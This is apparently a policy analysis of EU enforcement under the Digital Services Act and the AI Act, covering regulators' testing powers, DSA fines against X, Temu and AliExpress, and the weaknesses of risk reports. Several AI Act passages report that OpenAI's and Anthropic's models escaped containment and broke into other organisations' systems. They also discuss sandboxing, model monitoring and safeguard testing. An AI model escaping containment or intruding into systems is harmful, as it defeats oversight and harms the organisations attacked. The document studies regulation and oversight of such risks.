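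Under the Digital Services Act, if a serious breach continues and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, the Commission can ask the national regulator to seek a court order temporarily blocking access to the platform. It can't block access by itself. Under the AI Act, the Commission can directly require a provider to withdraw a model, and fine a provider that doesn't comply.

### Testing a model under Article 92

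The AI Office can evaluate a model for two reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. If the provider's documents and answers aren't enough to show whether it complies with the Act, the Office can evaluate the model to find out. It can also investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the board of member-state representatives.

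If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can also require new safeguards against it under Article 93 of the AI Act.

Regulation 2026/1755 sets out what access the Commission can demand. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation and can include:

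- the interface that paying customers use
- the source code and the model's weights
- the computers that run the model
- the model's internal state while it is answering, which evaluators may inspect and change
- everything the provider's own employees can use

METR has employee-like access at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. The Commission can require such access from any provider of a general-purpose model, including providers that have not signed the AI code.

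The Commission can also set minimum technical requirements, such as how fast the model must respond. This prevents a provider from formally complying while making the test impractical. A test with 10,000 attempts takes about a week at one attempt per minute, but ten weeks at one every ten minutes.

The provider may have to switch off any logging that could record what the Commission does with the model, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and block those exact requests but not similar ones.

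The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such ties don't automatically rule an expert out. A strict ban would exclude many of the people with the most experience of testing advanced models, because they gained that experience by working with AI companies. A provider can object to an expert, but it can't veto the appointment.

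In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. It needs only initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This power appears in the implementing regulation, not in Article 93, so a provider might argue in court that the Commission has given itself more power than the Act allows.

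### Three fines under the DSA

The Commission opened its first DSA proceedings, against X, on 18 December 2023. By early November 2026 it had opened proceedings against 12 providers, according to its own list. It had fined three of them.

| Company | Proceedings opened | Decision | Fine | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023 | 5 December 2025 | €120 million | Misleading blue tick, poor advertising archive, obstacles for researchers |
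| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 May 2026 | €200 million | Inadequate risk assessment |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 20 July 2026 | €550 million | Inadequate risk assessment and mitigation |

The Commission fined X for three breaches of transparency duties, not for its risk assessment (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X had sold the blue tick that once marked verified accounts, which made it easier for fraudsters to impersonate people. Its public archive of advertisements was unreliable, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. These duties are fairly specific, so the Commission could check X's conduct against them without first deciding how dangerous the platform was.

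The Temu decision was the first to penalise a platform for assessing its risks badly. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu based its 2024 assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own platform, and did not properly examine how recommendations and paid influencers could spread illegal products.

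To show that Temu had underestimated the risk, the Commission hired an independent organisation to buy products on the site. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had small parts that could come off and choke a child. Customs and product-safety authorities supplied further evidence.

To fine Temu, the Commission only had to show that the danger was greater than Temu had said and that Temu could have found this out, not that a particular charger had started a fire. Temu disagreed with the decision and considered the fine disproportionate. In *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, Jahangir (2026) sees the same approach in the proceedings against Meta, where the Commission looks at how the company builds its risk assessments as well as at the harm that follows.

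AliExpress similarly overestimated how well its system found and removed illegal products, and it didn't properly assess whether it had enough staff to review them, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, a summary by an EU documentation centre in Spain. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) adds that the company failed to reduce the risk. AliExpress plans to appeal, according to Oelofse's *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (2026).

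A fined company must also correct the breach, so the case continues after the fine. The Commission accepted X's action plan in July 2026, seven months after the fine, and Temu's in October. Temu promised a risk analysis tailored to its own site and "reliable metrics" to show whether its measures work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment. The Commission will therefore have waited more than two years after opening proceedings for the kind of assessment Temu should have written in 2024.

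### Commitments and unfinished cases

Companies can avoid a fine by offering commitments. On the day it fined X, partly over X's advertising archive, the Commission closed a case about TikTok's archive because TikTok had promised to improve it. In November 2026 Meta promised to make it easier to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). The Commission also accepted binding commitments over TikTok Lite in 2024 and from AliExpress in 2025, which makes four such cases.

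Commitments bring quicker changes than a long dispute, but when the Commission accepts them, it doesn't rule on whether the company broke the DSA, so other platforms don't learn whether similar conduct is legal. Commitments also don't protect a company from a fine over other problems. The Commission accepted AliExpress's commitments in June 2025 but sent it preliminary findings on the remaining issues the same day, and those led to the €550 million fine.

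Many cases have stalled between preliminary findings and a decision. TikTok received four sets of preliminary findings between October 2025 and early November 2026, and none had led to a fine by then. Temu's fine in May was only for failing to assess the risk of illegal products. In another case, the European Commission preliminarily found in November 2026 that Temu had also failed to reduce that risk (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

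The newest case also concerns a risk assessment. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed how likely and how serious scam advertisements were on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Some of the advertisements used AI-generated images of public figures to promote false investments. Meta had identified the risk of scams, but that risk remained largely unchanged through four yearly reports. Meta can still contest the findings.

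### The first requests under the AI Act

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. It asked all recipients about general-purpose models, and those with systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose law firm represents model providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

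Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, did not name the recipients. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. The questions to the most advanced developers covered three topics:

- **Security.** The Commission wants to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.
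- **Outside evaluation.** Companies have to explain how much access they give external evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations.
- **Monitoring.** They also have to explain how they follow the use of a model after release.

The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another one, and then fine the company if it still doesn't answer.

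In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about the break-ins by their models. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment and whether it had affected the EU. The companies also had to say what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security.

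On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc, writing on 6 December, does not say that either investigation had been formally opened.

These cases have begun at about the same speed as those under the DSA. The Commission sent X a request for information in October 2023, about seven weeks after the first platforms' duties began, and opened proceedings in December. If it opens an AI case in December 2026, that will again be about four months after its powers began. But it had a head start with AI, because providers' duties had already applied for a year.

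### Staff, experts and money

The AI Office had more than 140 employees in spring 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

The Commission can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, appointed in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. They warn the AI Office about systemic risks and advise it on classifying and testing models. Most are academics, and no country may have more than three nationals on the panel, according to the Commission. Members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who both helped lead the drafting of the AI code's safety chapter.

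The panel's members have already influenced enforcement by contributing questions to the October requests, but they aren't full-time investigators. At the end of November, the panel was still working out the scope of its first projects on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

The DSA teams have more secure funding. Article 43 of the DSA requires very large platforms to pay a yearly fee that covers the cost of supervision, up to 0.05% of a provider's worldwide net income. A company with a profit of €10 billion pays at most €5 million, and one without a profit pays nothing. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the first fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission should have set the calculation method in a delegated act. The court left the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct this.

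The AI Act has no fee for model providers comparable to the DSA's, so the AI Office has to compete with other priorities for money from the EU's budget. Copying the DSA's fee might not help much, because AI companies that spend more on computing than they earn would pay nothing. A fee based on turnover or training compute would be more reliable.

### Which team handles a model built into a platform?

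In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI gave the AI Office the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on AI systems embedded in very large platforms and search engines. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* notes that national authorities remain responsible for AI in areas such as policing, border control, the courts and financial institutions.

In Grok's case, the Commission's DSA team examines whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding the chatbot to its network. The AI Office enforces the AI Act for both the chatbot and the model behind it. It would probably also enforce the new ban on sexual deepfakes against Grok on X, while national authorities deal with small apps that have no link to a large platform. If a bank used the same model to decide on loans, a national authority would supervise the bank's system.

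The AI Office and the DSA team belong to the same Commission department, so they can coordinate easily. They will need to, because Recital 118 creates a presumption that risk management under the DSA also satisfies the AI Act's matching duties. The AI Office can hardly decide whether X may rely on that presumption without knowing what the DSA team thinks of X's risk assessment. Because the teams share a department, a political decision to treat a company leniently could also affect both cases at once.

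### Has political pressure slowed enforcement?

The Commission is a political body that also negotiates trade for the EU, and critics suspect that it delays cases against American companies to avoid a dispute with Washington. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called the fine against X lower than expected and predicted more tension with the White House. The Commission did not base the fine on the revenue of Elon Musk's other businesses, although doing so would have allowed a much larger one.

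The three fines fit this suspicion in one respect, since Temu and AliExpress, both Chinese-owned, account for €750 million of the €870 million total. The Commission has also not yet decided the parts of its 2023 case against X that concern illegal content and disinformation, and it took 31 months to reach preliminary findings on Meta's scam advertisements.

The time the Commission took to issue each fine shows no clear pattern, at about 19 months for Temu, 24 for X and 28 for AliExpress. Cases against online shops are also easier to prove, because investigators can buy a charger and compare it with a legal safety limit, while no such limit exists for disinformation. This difference explains the delay over Meta's scam advertisements less well, because scams are plainly illegal and the Commission could count how often people saw them.

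The Commission has also acted when it was politically awkward. In *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025), EDRi welcomed the fine as proof that the law works despite political pressure. The Commission opened the Grok investigation the month after the fine. Virkkunen (2025), in *Parliamentary question*, described DSA enforcement as "swift and decisive", but the first fine came more than two years after the platforms' duties began, which is hard to call swift. Trade pressure may have slowed some cases or reduced some fines, but three decisions are too few to show it.

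Even without political pressure, such delays would be a bigger problem for AI. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 and takes as long as it did in the three cases that ended in fines, it will decide them between July 2028 and April 2029. Both companies will probably have replaced the models involved several times by then. A fine could still deter the companies from taking similar risks, but only interim measures or early commitments could protect people from the models in use in the meantime.

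### Are AI companies easier to supervise than platforms?

The Commission supervises 28 very large platforms and search engines under the DSA. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, and the AI Office can test those models directly. It should therefore learn more about each model than the DSA teams can about a social network with a hundred million users.

The Temu case shows how a test could support a decision. If a provider's Model Report concludes that its model can't break into a well-defended network, but the AI Office's experts use the model to do so in 3 of 50 attempts, they have shown that the provider underestimated the risk, as the test purchases showed that Temu had. They don't need to predict how many criminals will use the model to show this. But if the provider reported the ability correctly and considers it acceptable, the test won't establish whether that judgement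 breaches Article 55.

The number of companies may not stay small. Tens of models were about to pass the compute threshold in spring 2026. The AI Office also enforces the basic duties on providers below the threshold; for example, it has sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies. It now has to deal with AI systems inside large platforms too. A safety unit of about 40 people can examine a few models thoroughly, but probably not every important release.

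Direct testing is also least useful for the cases the Commission is considering first. The Commission already knows that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could break into other organisations' systems, because they have done so. It needs to find out what the companies knew beforehand, why their containment failed and who decided to run the tests. That evidence is in internal messages, security records and test transcripts. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its first, smaller search had missed an incident, and the AI Office could not realistically repeat that search by hand.

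The Commission can demand such records and fine a company that supplies false ones. But it can't inspect a model provider's offices as it can a platform's, so it may never learn of a document that the company overlooks or leaves out.

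## Will AI companies repeat the failures of the platforms' reports?

Reviewers have found much the same weaknesses in the platforms' risk reports year after year. The reports list many safeguards but rarely contain the evidence an outsider would need to check them. AI companies have some of the same reasons to write weak reports, above all because they judge their own products. Their reports are most likely to avoid these weaknesses when they cover weapons and hacking, where a test can prove a company wrong.

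### Three rounds, five gaps

One comparison covers three rounds of platform assessments. For ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society organisation in The Hague, read the reports of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from 2023 to 2025. It concentrated on fundamental rights and found five gaps:

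- The reports gave little detail on how the platform had identified each risk and judged its severity and probability.
- They treated fundamental rights less carefully than other risks, and barely examined the harm that safeguards can do to those rights.
- They lacked data to support their claims.
- They didn't explain how outside advice had changed the results.
- They paid little attention to differences between EU countries and languages.

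In its 2025 report, TikTok rated the remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium". It listed the five rights it considered most relevant but didn't rate them separately, so a reader can't tell whether TikTok was more worried about privacy or free speech. X sorted its risks into three tiers without disclosing the criteria for each tier. YouTube discussed the danger of other companies obtaining its users' data, but not how its own profiling for advertising affects users' privacy.

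The companies had published some of the missing evidence in other documents. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints about its moderation decisions and reversed its decision in 247,357 cases, just over half. TikTok restored about 43% of the items people complained about, while reporting that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate. Neither company seriously discussed in its risk assessment why so many complaints succeeded.

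The two TikTok figures could both be right. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and is wrong about 2% of them, or 20,000. If the users who wrote 10,000 of those 20,000 posts complain, along with 13,000 users whose posts deserved removal, about 43% of the complaints will succeed. But a risk assessment should include such an explanation, because wrongful removals restrict free expression.

X used a weaker statistic to conclude that the labels it uses to limit a post's reach were roughly 99% accurate. Users appealed about 2% of the labels, and 1% of those appeals succeeded. Out of 100,000 labelled posts, that would be 2,000 appeals and 20 reversals. The success rate doesn't measure how accurate the labels were on the other 98,000 posts, where no one appealed. X also had no moderators for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages.

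The reports improved in some ways. Most of the first ones had no separate section on fundamental rights, but by the third round only YouTube's lacked one. Platforms also admitted more often that a safeguard such as automated removal can harm people's rights. ECNL found the later reports easier to read but saw no meaningful improvement in their content.

### Blaming users and overlooking design

The Knight-Georgetown Institute called the first reports, from 19 services, an important step towards transparency, but concluded that they provided no new information about the platforms' risks or whether the safeguards work. Many of the reports focused on what users post and neglected the design of the service. For example, the seven pages on well-being in Snap's report don't cover Quick Add, a feature that can recommend adults to minors.

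Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) describes the same problem in the reports published in November 2025. The two civil society organisations looked at risks to elections and public debate, and rated the reports on a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong", with "limited" in the middle.

| What the reviewers rated | Meta (Facebook, Instagram) | Google (Search, YouTube) | LinkedIn |
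|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of risks from the service's design | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| Breadth of risks to public debate | Weak | Limited | Weak |
| Whether outsiders can assess the safeguards | Very weak | Weak | Weak |
| Openness about staff and outside advice | Weak | Limited | Limited |

Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although influencers and young people matter much more on Instagram. LinkedIn came closest to examining its own design, but largely concluded that its professional character keeps the risk low.

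These reviewers are campaigners with their own idea of a good report. ECNL, for instance, measured the platforms against recommendations it had helped to write. The reviewers also saw only the public versions of the reports. But the Commission, which sees the full versions, has reached similar conclusions in its cases against Temu and AliExpress, so the weaknesses aren't due only to what companies leave out of the public versions.

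### Nobody has said what a good report contains

The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, must publish a yearly report that includes best practices for reducing systemic risk. Its second report (2026) covered 23 platforms and two search engines but didn't describe any measure as best or even good practice. The board warned that companies may adopt a measure because it is cheap, and that the mention of a screen-time tool doesn't mean the tool works. It added that nothing in the report was guidance on how to comply.

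The Board explained that the DSA is still at an early stage and said later editions would draw on enforcement decisions such as the Temu fine. It may also have been cautious for a tactical reason, since a platform could quote the Board's praise in its defence if the Commission later investigated the same measure.

*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a study of the Board's first report, argues that the Board needs to examine the companies' assessments critically and use independent research. Liberties and EPD fear that platforms will conclude from the Board's restraint that small procedural improvements are enough.

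ECNL and the Knight-Georgetown Institute want the Commission to specify what data a risk assessment should contain. Platforms had no such instructions when they wrote the three rounds of assessments that ECNL studied, and the Commission had not yet fined anyone for a poor one. Some of the weakness of these assessments may therefore come from slow supervision rather than from self-assessment itself. The assessments due in August 2026 were the first that most of these platforms had to write after the Temu fine.

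### Who expects the same from AI companies?

As early as 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Barata criticised the DSA's systemic-risk duty and wrote that "the same concerns apply to the AI Act." They were worried about free speech, not the quality of the reports.

In *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, Khutsishvili (2025) comes closer to predicting empty reports. Khutsishvili argues that the Act's definition of risk assumes people can foresee harms and estimate their probability, but that they can't do this for models that behave unpredictably in complicated social settings. Assessments could then give regulators "a false sense of confidence".

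The accusation that risk reports are theatre was first made against platforms. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Warns of Compliance Theatre Ahead of DSA Risk Assessment Reports* objected that regulators had to take platforms at their word, because the companies identified their own risks and had no clear guidance on metrics. Regulators could face the same problem with an AI company that chooses its own tests and thresholds.

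Khutsishvili's argument is strong when applied to the probability of a pandemic or a distorted election, but weaker when applied to the AI code's capability tiers, which depend on what a model can do. Whether AI companies' reports will be as weak as the platforms' therefore depends on which causes of that weakness also apply to AI companies.

### Companies judging their own products

Platforms and AI companies both assess themselves and choose the outsiders who check the result. When X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave relatively critical opinions, X hired another firm, BDO (DSA Observatory, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, 2025). An AI company can also stop using an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

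The conflict of interest is stronger for some risks than for others. A platform that finds that its feed is addictive may have to weaken the feature that earns its money. An AI company earns almost nothing from people who want to make nerve agents, so it can admit that danger and block the requests without losing much revenue. But the skills a model needs for hacking are close to the programming skills customers pay for. Evidence that a model is hard to control could also delay its launch while competitors release theirs. And if a chatbot becomes popular because lonely people grow attached to it, its maker has much the same conflict as a platform with an addictive feed.

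The AI code tries to limit the conflict by requiring outside testing in many cases and by dividing responsibility inside the company. According to a study the European Commission published in October 2026, signatories must assign separate responsibilities for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

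If a product manager responsible for hacking risk wants to release a model, someone else at the company has to check whether the evidence supports the release. The check could catch an honest mistake or overconfidence, but it is less likely to stop a chief executive determined to launch, because everyone involved works for the same company.

### No agreed metric

Common metrics are hard to find for the platforms partly because the platforms are so different. The Board's report covers Booking.com, Wikipedia and Pornhub, among others, and no one could use a single number to compare a fake hotel listing with a false encyclopaedia entry. The most advanced AI models are much more alike, so testers can give them all the same hacking task.

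The AI code requires measurable capability tiers for its four specified risks but lets each signatory choose its own. If one company started its top tier for hacking when a model breaks into a test network in 5% of attempts, and another at 20%, a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would be in the top tier only at the first company. The AI Office could still see the difference and ask the second company to justify its threshold. A regulator cannot make this kind of comparison with TikTok's "medium".

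Harmful manipulation is harder to compare. A company could define a tier by how often a chatbot changes people's minds in a test, but the result would depend heavily on the topic and the people taking part.

### Safeguards without proof that they work

TikTok's assessment cited the amount of illegal content it removed before anyone complained as evidence that its safeguards worked. That number means little without the total amount of illegal content on the platform. If a platform removes 900,000 illegal posts, it has caught 90% of them if there were a million, but only 9% if there were ten million. ECNL adds that the figure doesn't show how many lawful posts the platform removed by mistake.

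An AI company can directly measure how well some safeguards work. It can ask a model for dangerous help 500 times with the safeguards switched off and 500 times with them on. If the model gives useful help in 400 attempts without the safeguards and in 5 with them, the safeguards have cut the success rate from 80% to 1% in that test. An outside evaluator can repeat the experiment and try requests the company hadn't thought of.

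Such a result can go out of date within days if someone finds a new way around the safeguards. It also applies only to the copies the company controls. But it is the kind of comparison that ECNL and the Knight-Georgetown Institute couldn't find in the platforms' reports.

The effect of measures against discrimination is harder to prove. A company can test whether a model treats CVs differently when they differ only in the name, but that doesn't show whether employers using the model hire more fairly. AI companies' reports on such risks could easily end up like the platforms' reports, which list many measures but give little evidence of their effect.

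### Little outside consultation

Recital 90 of the DSA encourages platforms to involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society in their assessments. ECNL found that governments and law enforcement authorities dominated X's consultations. TikTok reported taking part in RightsCon, a digital rights conference, but didn't explain what it had learned there. The Board likewise warned that a consultation isn't necessarily meaningful just because a company mentions it.

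The outsiders involved under the AI code are mainly technical evaluators. That suits testing a model for biological weapons risks, where a virologist can contribute much more than a public meeting, but it suits discrimination less well. A recruiter might know that managers treat a model's score as final, and a rejected applicant might know that nobody will explain the score, but neither is likely to work for an evaluation company. The code doesn't require AI companies to seek feedback from users, so they could easily repeat this failure for the risks where consultation matters most.

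### Reports written with lawyers in mind

An article in Lawfare predicts that "risk-averse legal departments" will try to limit public reports to what is necessary. A platform that admits its feed harms teenagers gives evidence to the families suing it. An AI company has the same reason to be careful about what it publishes, especially once its models have caused damage.

Sending the full Model Report to the AI Office in confidence reduces this pressure, but the Office can still use the report against the company. Under the DSA, the Commission also receives fuller reports than the public sees, yet Temu's assessment was inadequate. Confidentiality may make honest companies more candid without giving careless ones a reason to do more research.

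### Early signs from AI companies

The evidence on AI companies' own reports is still limited and comes mostly from firms that chose to publish. Some of the problems seem similar to those in the platforms' reports. The Future of Life Institute noticed that some safety frameworks lack thresholds, which resembles X's failure to define its risk tiers. METR judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested.

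One important difference is that METR could dispute particular claims because Anthropic had explained its reasoning in some detail, while ECNL often couldn't tell how a platform had reached its rating. But Anthropic is among the more open companies, so its reports may be better than most. Outsiders can't check this because most Model Reports are confidential.

### The case for expecting better reports

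The strongest reason to hope that AI companies will do better is that they need to know about some of the risks themselves. A company that doesn't know whether its model can escape from a test environment is putting its own computers at risk. Several companies tested for dangerous capabilities before EU law required it, and they employ researchers to look for such problems.

Only a few companies make the most advanced models, and the AI Office can test those models itself. If a company exaggerates its safeguards against hacking, those tests could reveal it. Meta doesn't take that risk when it describes its contribution to public debate in general terms.

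But knowledgeable staff don't guarantee an honest report. TikTok's risk assessment left out its own teams' doubts about screen-time tools. An AI company's Model Report could likewise omit or greatly understate a problem that its researchers found.

Routine could also lower the quality of the reports. Participants at the 2025 workshop that Jóźwiak summarised thought platforms seemed largely untroubled by the assessments and generally took "paths of least resistance". An AI company that releases a new model every few weeks might start copying text from its previous report, particularly if the AI Office has accepted that text before.

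AI companies' reports on cyberattacks and weapons will probably be better than the platforms' reports, because outsiders can rerun many of the tests. Companies have fewer agreed tests for manipulation and discrimination, and more room to choose a flattering method, so their reports on those risks are much more likely to repeat the platforms' failures.

### Should companies decide how much risk is acceptable?

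Even an excellent report wouldn't resolve the objection that private companies and the Commission shouldn't be making these decisions at all. Palumbo's *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion* turns this objection into a legal argument that both regimes conflict with the EU treaties.

The argument relies on the Meroni doctrine, named after a 1958 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had delegated powers over the scrap metal market to private bodies. The Court held that a public authority may delegate clearly defined tasks that judges can review against objective criteria, but not wide freedom to choose between competing public goals. For example, a private body could calculate a levy using a fixed formula but couldn't decide whether to favour cheap steel or protect struggling producers.

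The Court took the same view in later cases. The treaties let the Commission supplement a law only on non-essential points, and the Court treats political choices as essential. In a case about surveillance of the EU's sea borders, it held that the legislature had to be involved in making rules that let guards seize ships and detain people, because these powers seriously interfered with fundamental rights. It didn't matter whether guards would actually use the powers.

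Palumbo uses these principles to make three arguments about systemic risk. First, judges can't properly review a company's judgement about healthy civic discourse because they have no objective criteria for deciding what it is. Second, the laws' central aim is to protect interests such as civic discourse, yet they leave companies and the Commission to decide what protection means in practice. Third, a platform that hides lawful posts to reduce a risk restricts its users' freedom of expression, even though no law defines those posts as unacceptable.

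*Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, a shorter version of the argument on I-CONnect, warns that the lack of objective criteria makes arbitrary decisions more likely. It also objects that the Commission, an executive body, can intervene in choices that belong to the legislature.

When the Parliament and the Council passed the DSA, they listed the interests to protect and required measures to be reasonable and proportionate and to take account of fundamental rights, so they arguably made the political choice themselves. Palumbo finds these limits too flexible. A platform could label a misleading post, show it to fewer people or leave it alone, and call any of the three proportionate.

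It is uncertain whether the Court would agree, because it has never ruled on political discretion in risk regulation, as Palumbo acknowledges. Requiring a company to make its own product safer is also different from giving a private body power over others. A company that withholds a dangerous model is mostly deciding about its own property, so the Meroni argument fits the AI Act less well than the DSA. The argument could still apply if millions of people came to rely on a few chatbots for information and the makers blocked lawful answers to reduce a systemic risk.

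### Politics disguised as risk management

Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, focuses more on politics than on the treaties. The DSA's risks are so broad and open to dispute that their meaning depends on who interprets them. Palumbo draws on Griffin's point that the language of risk can hide political conflict and favour people with technical expertise.

A parliament could debate whether to allow advertising based on personal data at all, but risk assessors usually take the business as given and consider how to make it less harmful. Anyone who wants to object then has to argue about severity scores and mitigation measures.

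The Commission's involvement doesn't make the choices less political. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* notes that Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, urged platforms to remove more disinformation and Hamas-related content at the start of the war in Gaza. Civil society organisations accused him of encouraging companies to suppress objectionable political views. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata fear that officials could use the AI Act's reference to "society as a whole" in a similar way. A company might then make its chatbot avoid certain opinions about a war because an official had called them a systemic risk.

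### Is the objection weaker for weapons and hacking?

Whether a model can break into a particular network is a question of fact. Experts can repeat the test, judges can review their evidence, and hardly anyone considers attacks on hospitals a legitimate political cause. In these respects, the objection that companies are settling political disputes largely does not apply to technical hazards.

No test can show how much danger is worth accepting. Suppose a new model would help hospitals find and repair a thousand security flaws a year, but would also raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack from 1% to 2%. A company that releases the model makes that choice for millions of people who have never used its products and may get none of the benefits. A company that signs the AI code sets its own criteria for the decision, and the Commission judges afterwards whether those criteria satisfy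 the Act.

Griffin's objection also applies to technical hazards. A Model Report may show that a system for automating AI research is secure, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should build one. That choice could affect jobs, military power and people's control over AI, and it is at least as much a matter for parliament as the rules on online advertising.

The Parliament and the Council could take back part of the decision by writing a few limits into the AI Act. For instance, they could ban the release of any model that gives untrained people effective help with a biological weapon, and leave the AI Office to decide how to test for this. Such a ban would be easier to enforce than a maximum probability of disaster, which nobody can measure reliably. However, a fixed limit could soon be out of date, and Palumbo accepts that lawmakers may be slow to adapt and open to political bias.

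A company could also raise the delegation argument in court if the Commission fined it under Article 55. If the judges agreed and set the duty aside, the company would have even more freedom to decide what risk is acceptable until lawmakers replaced the duty.
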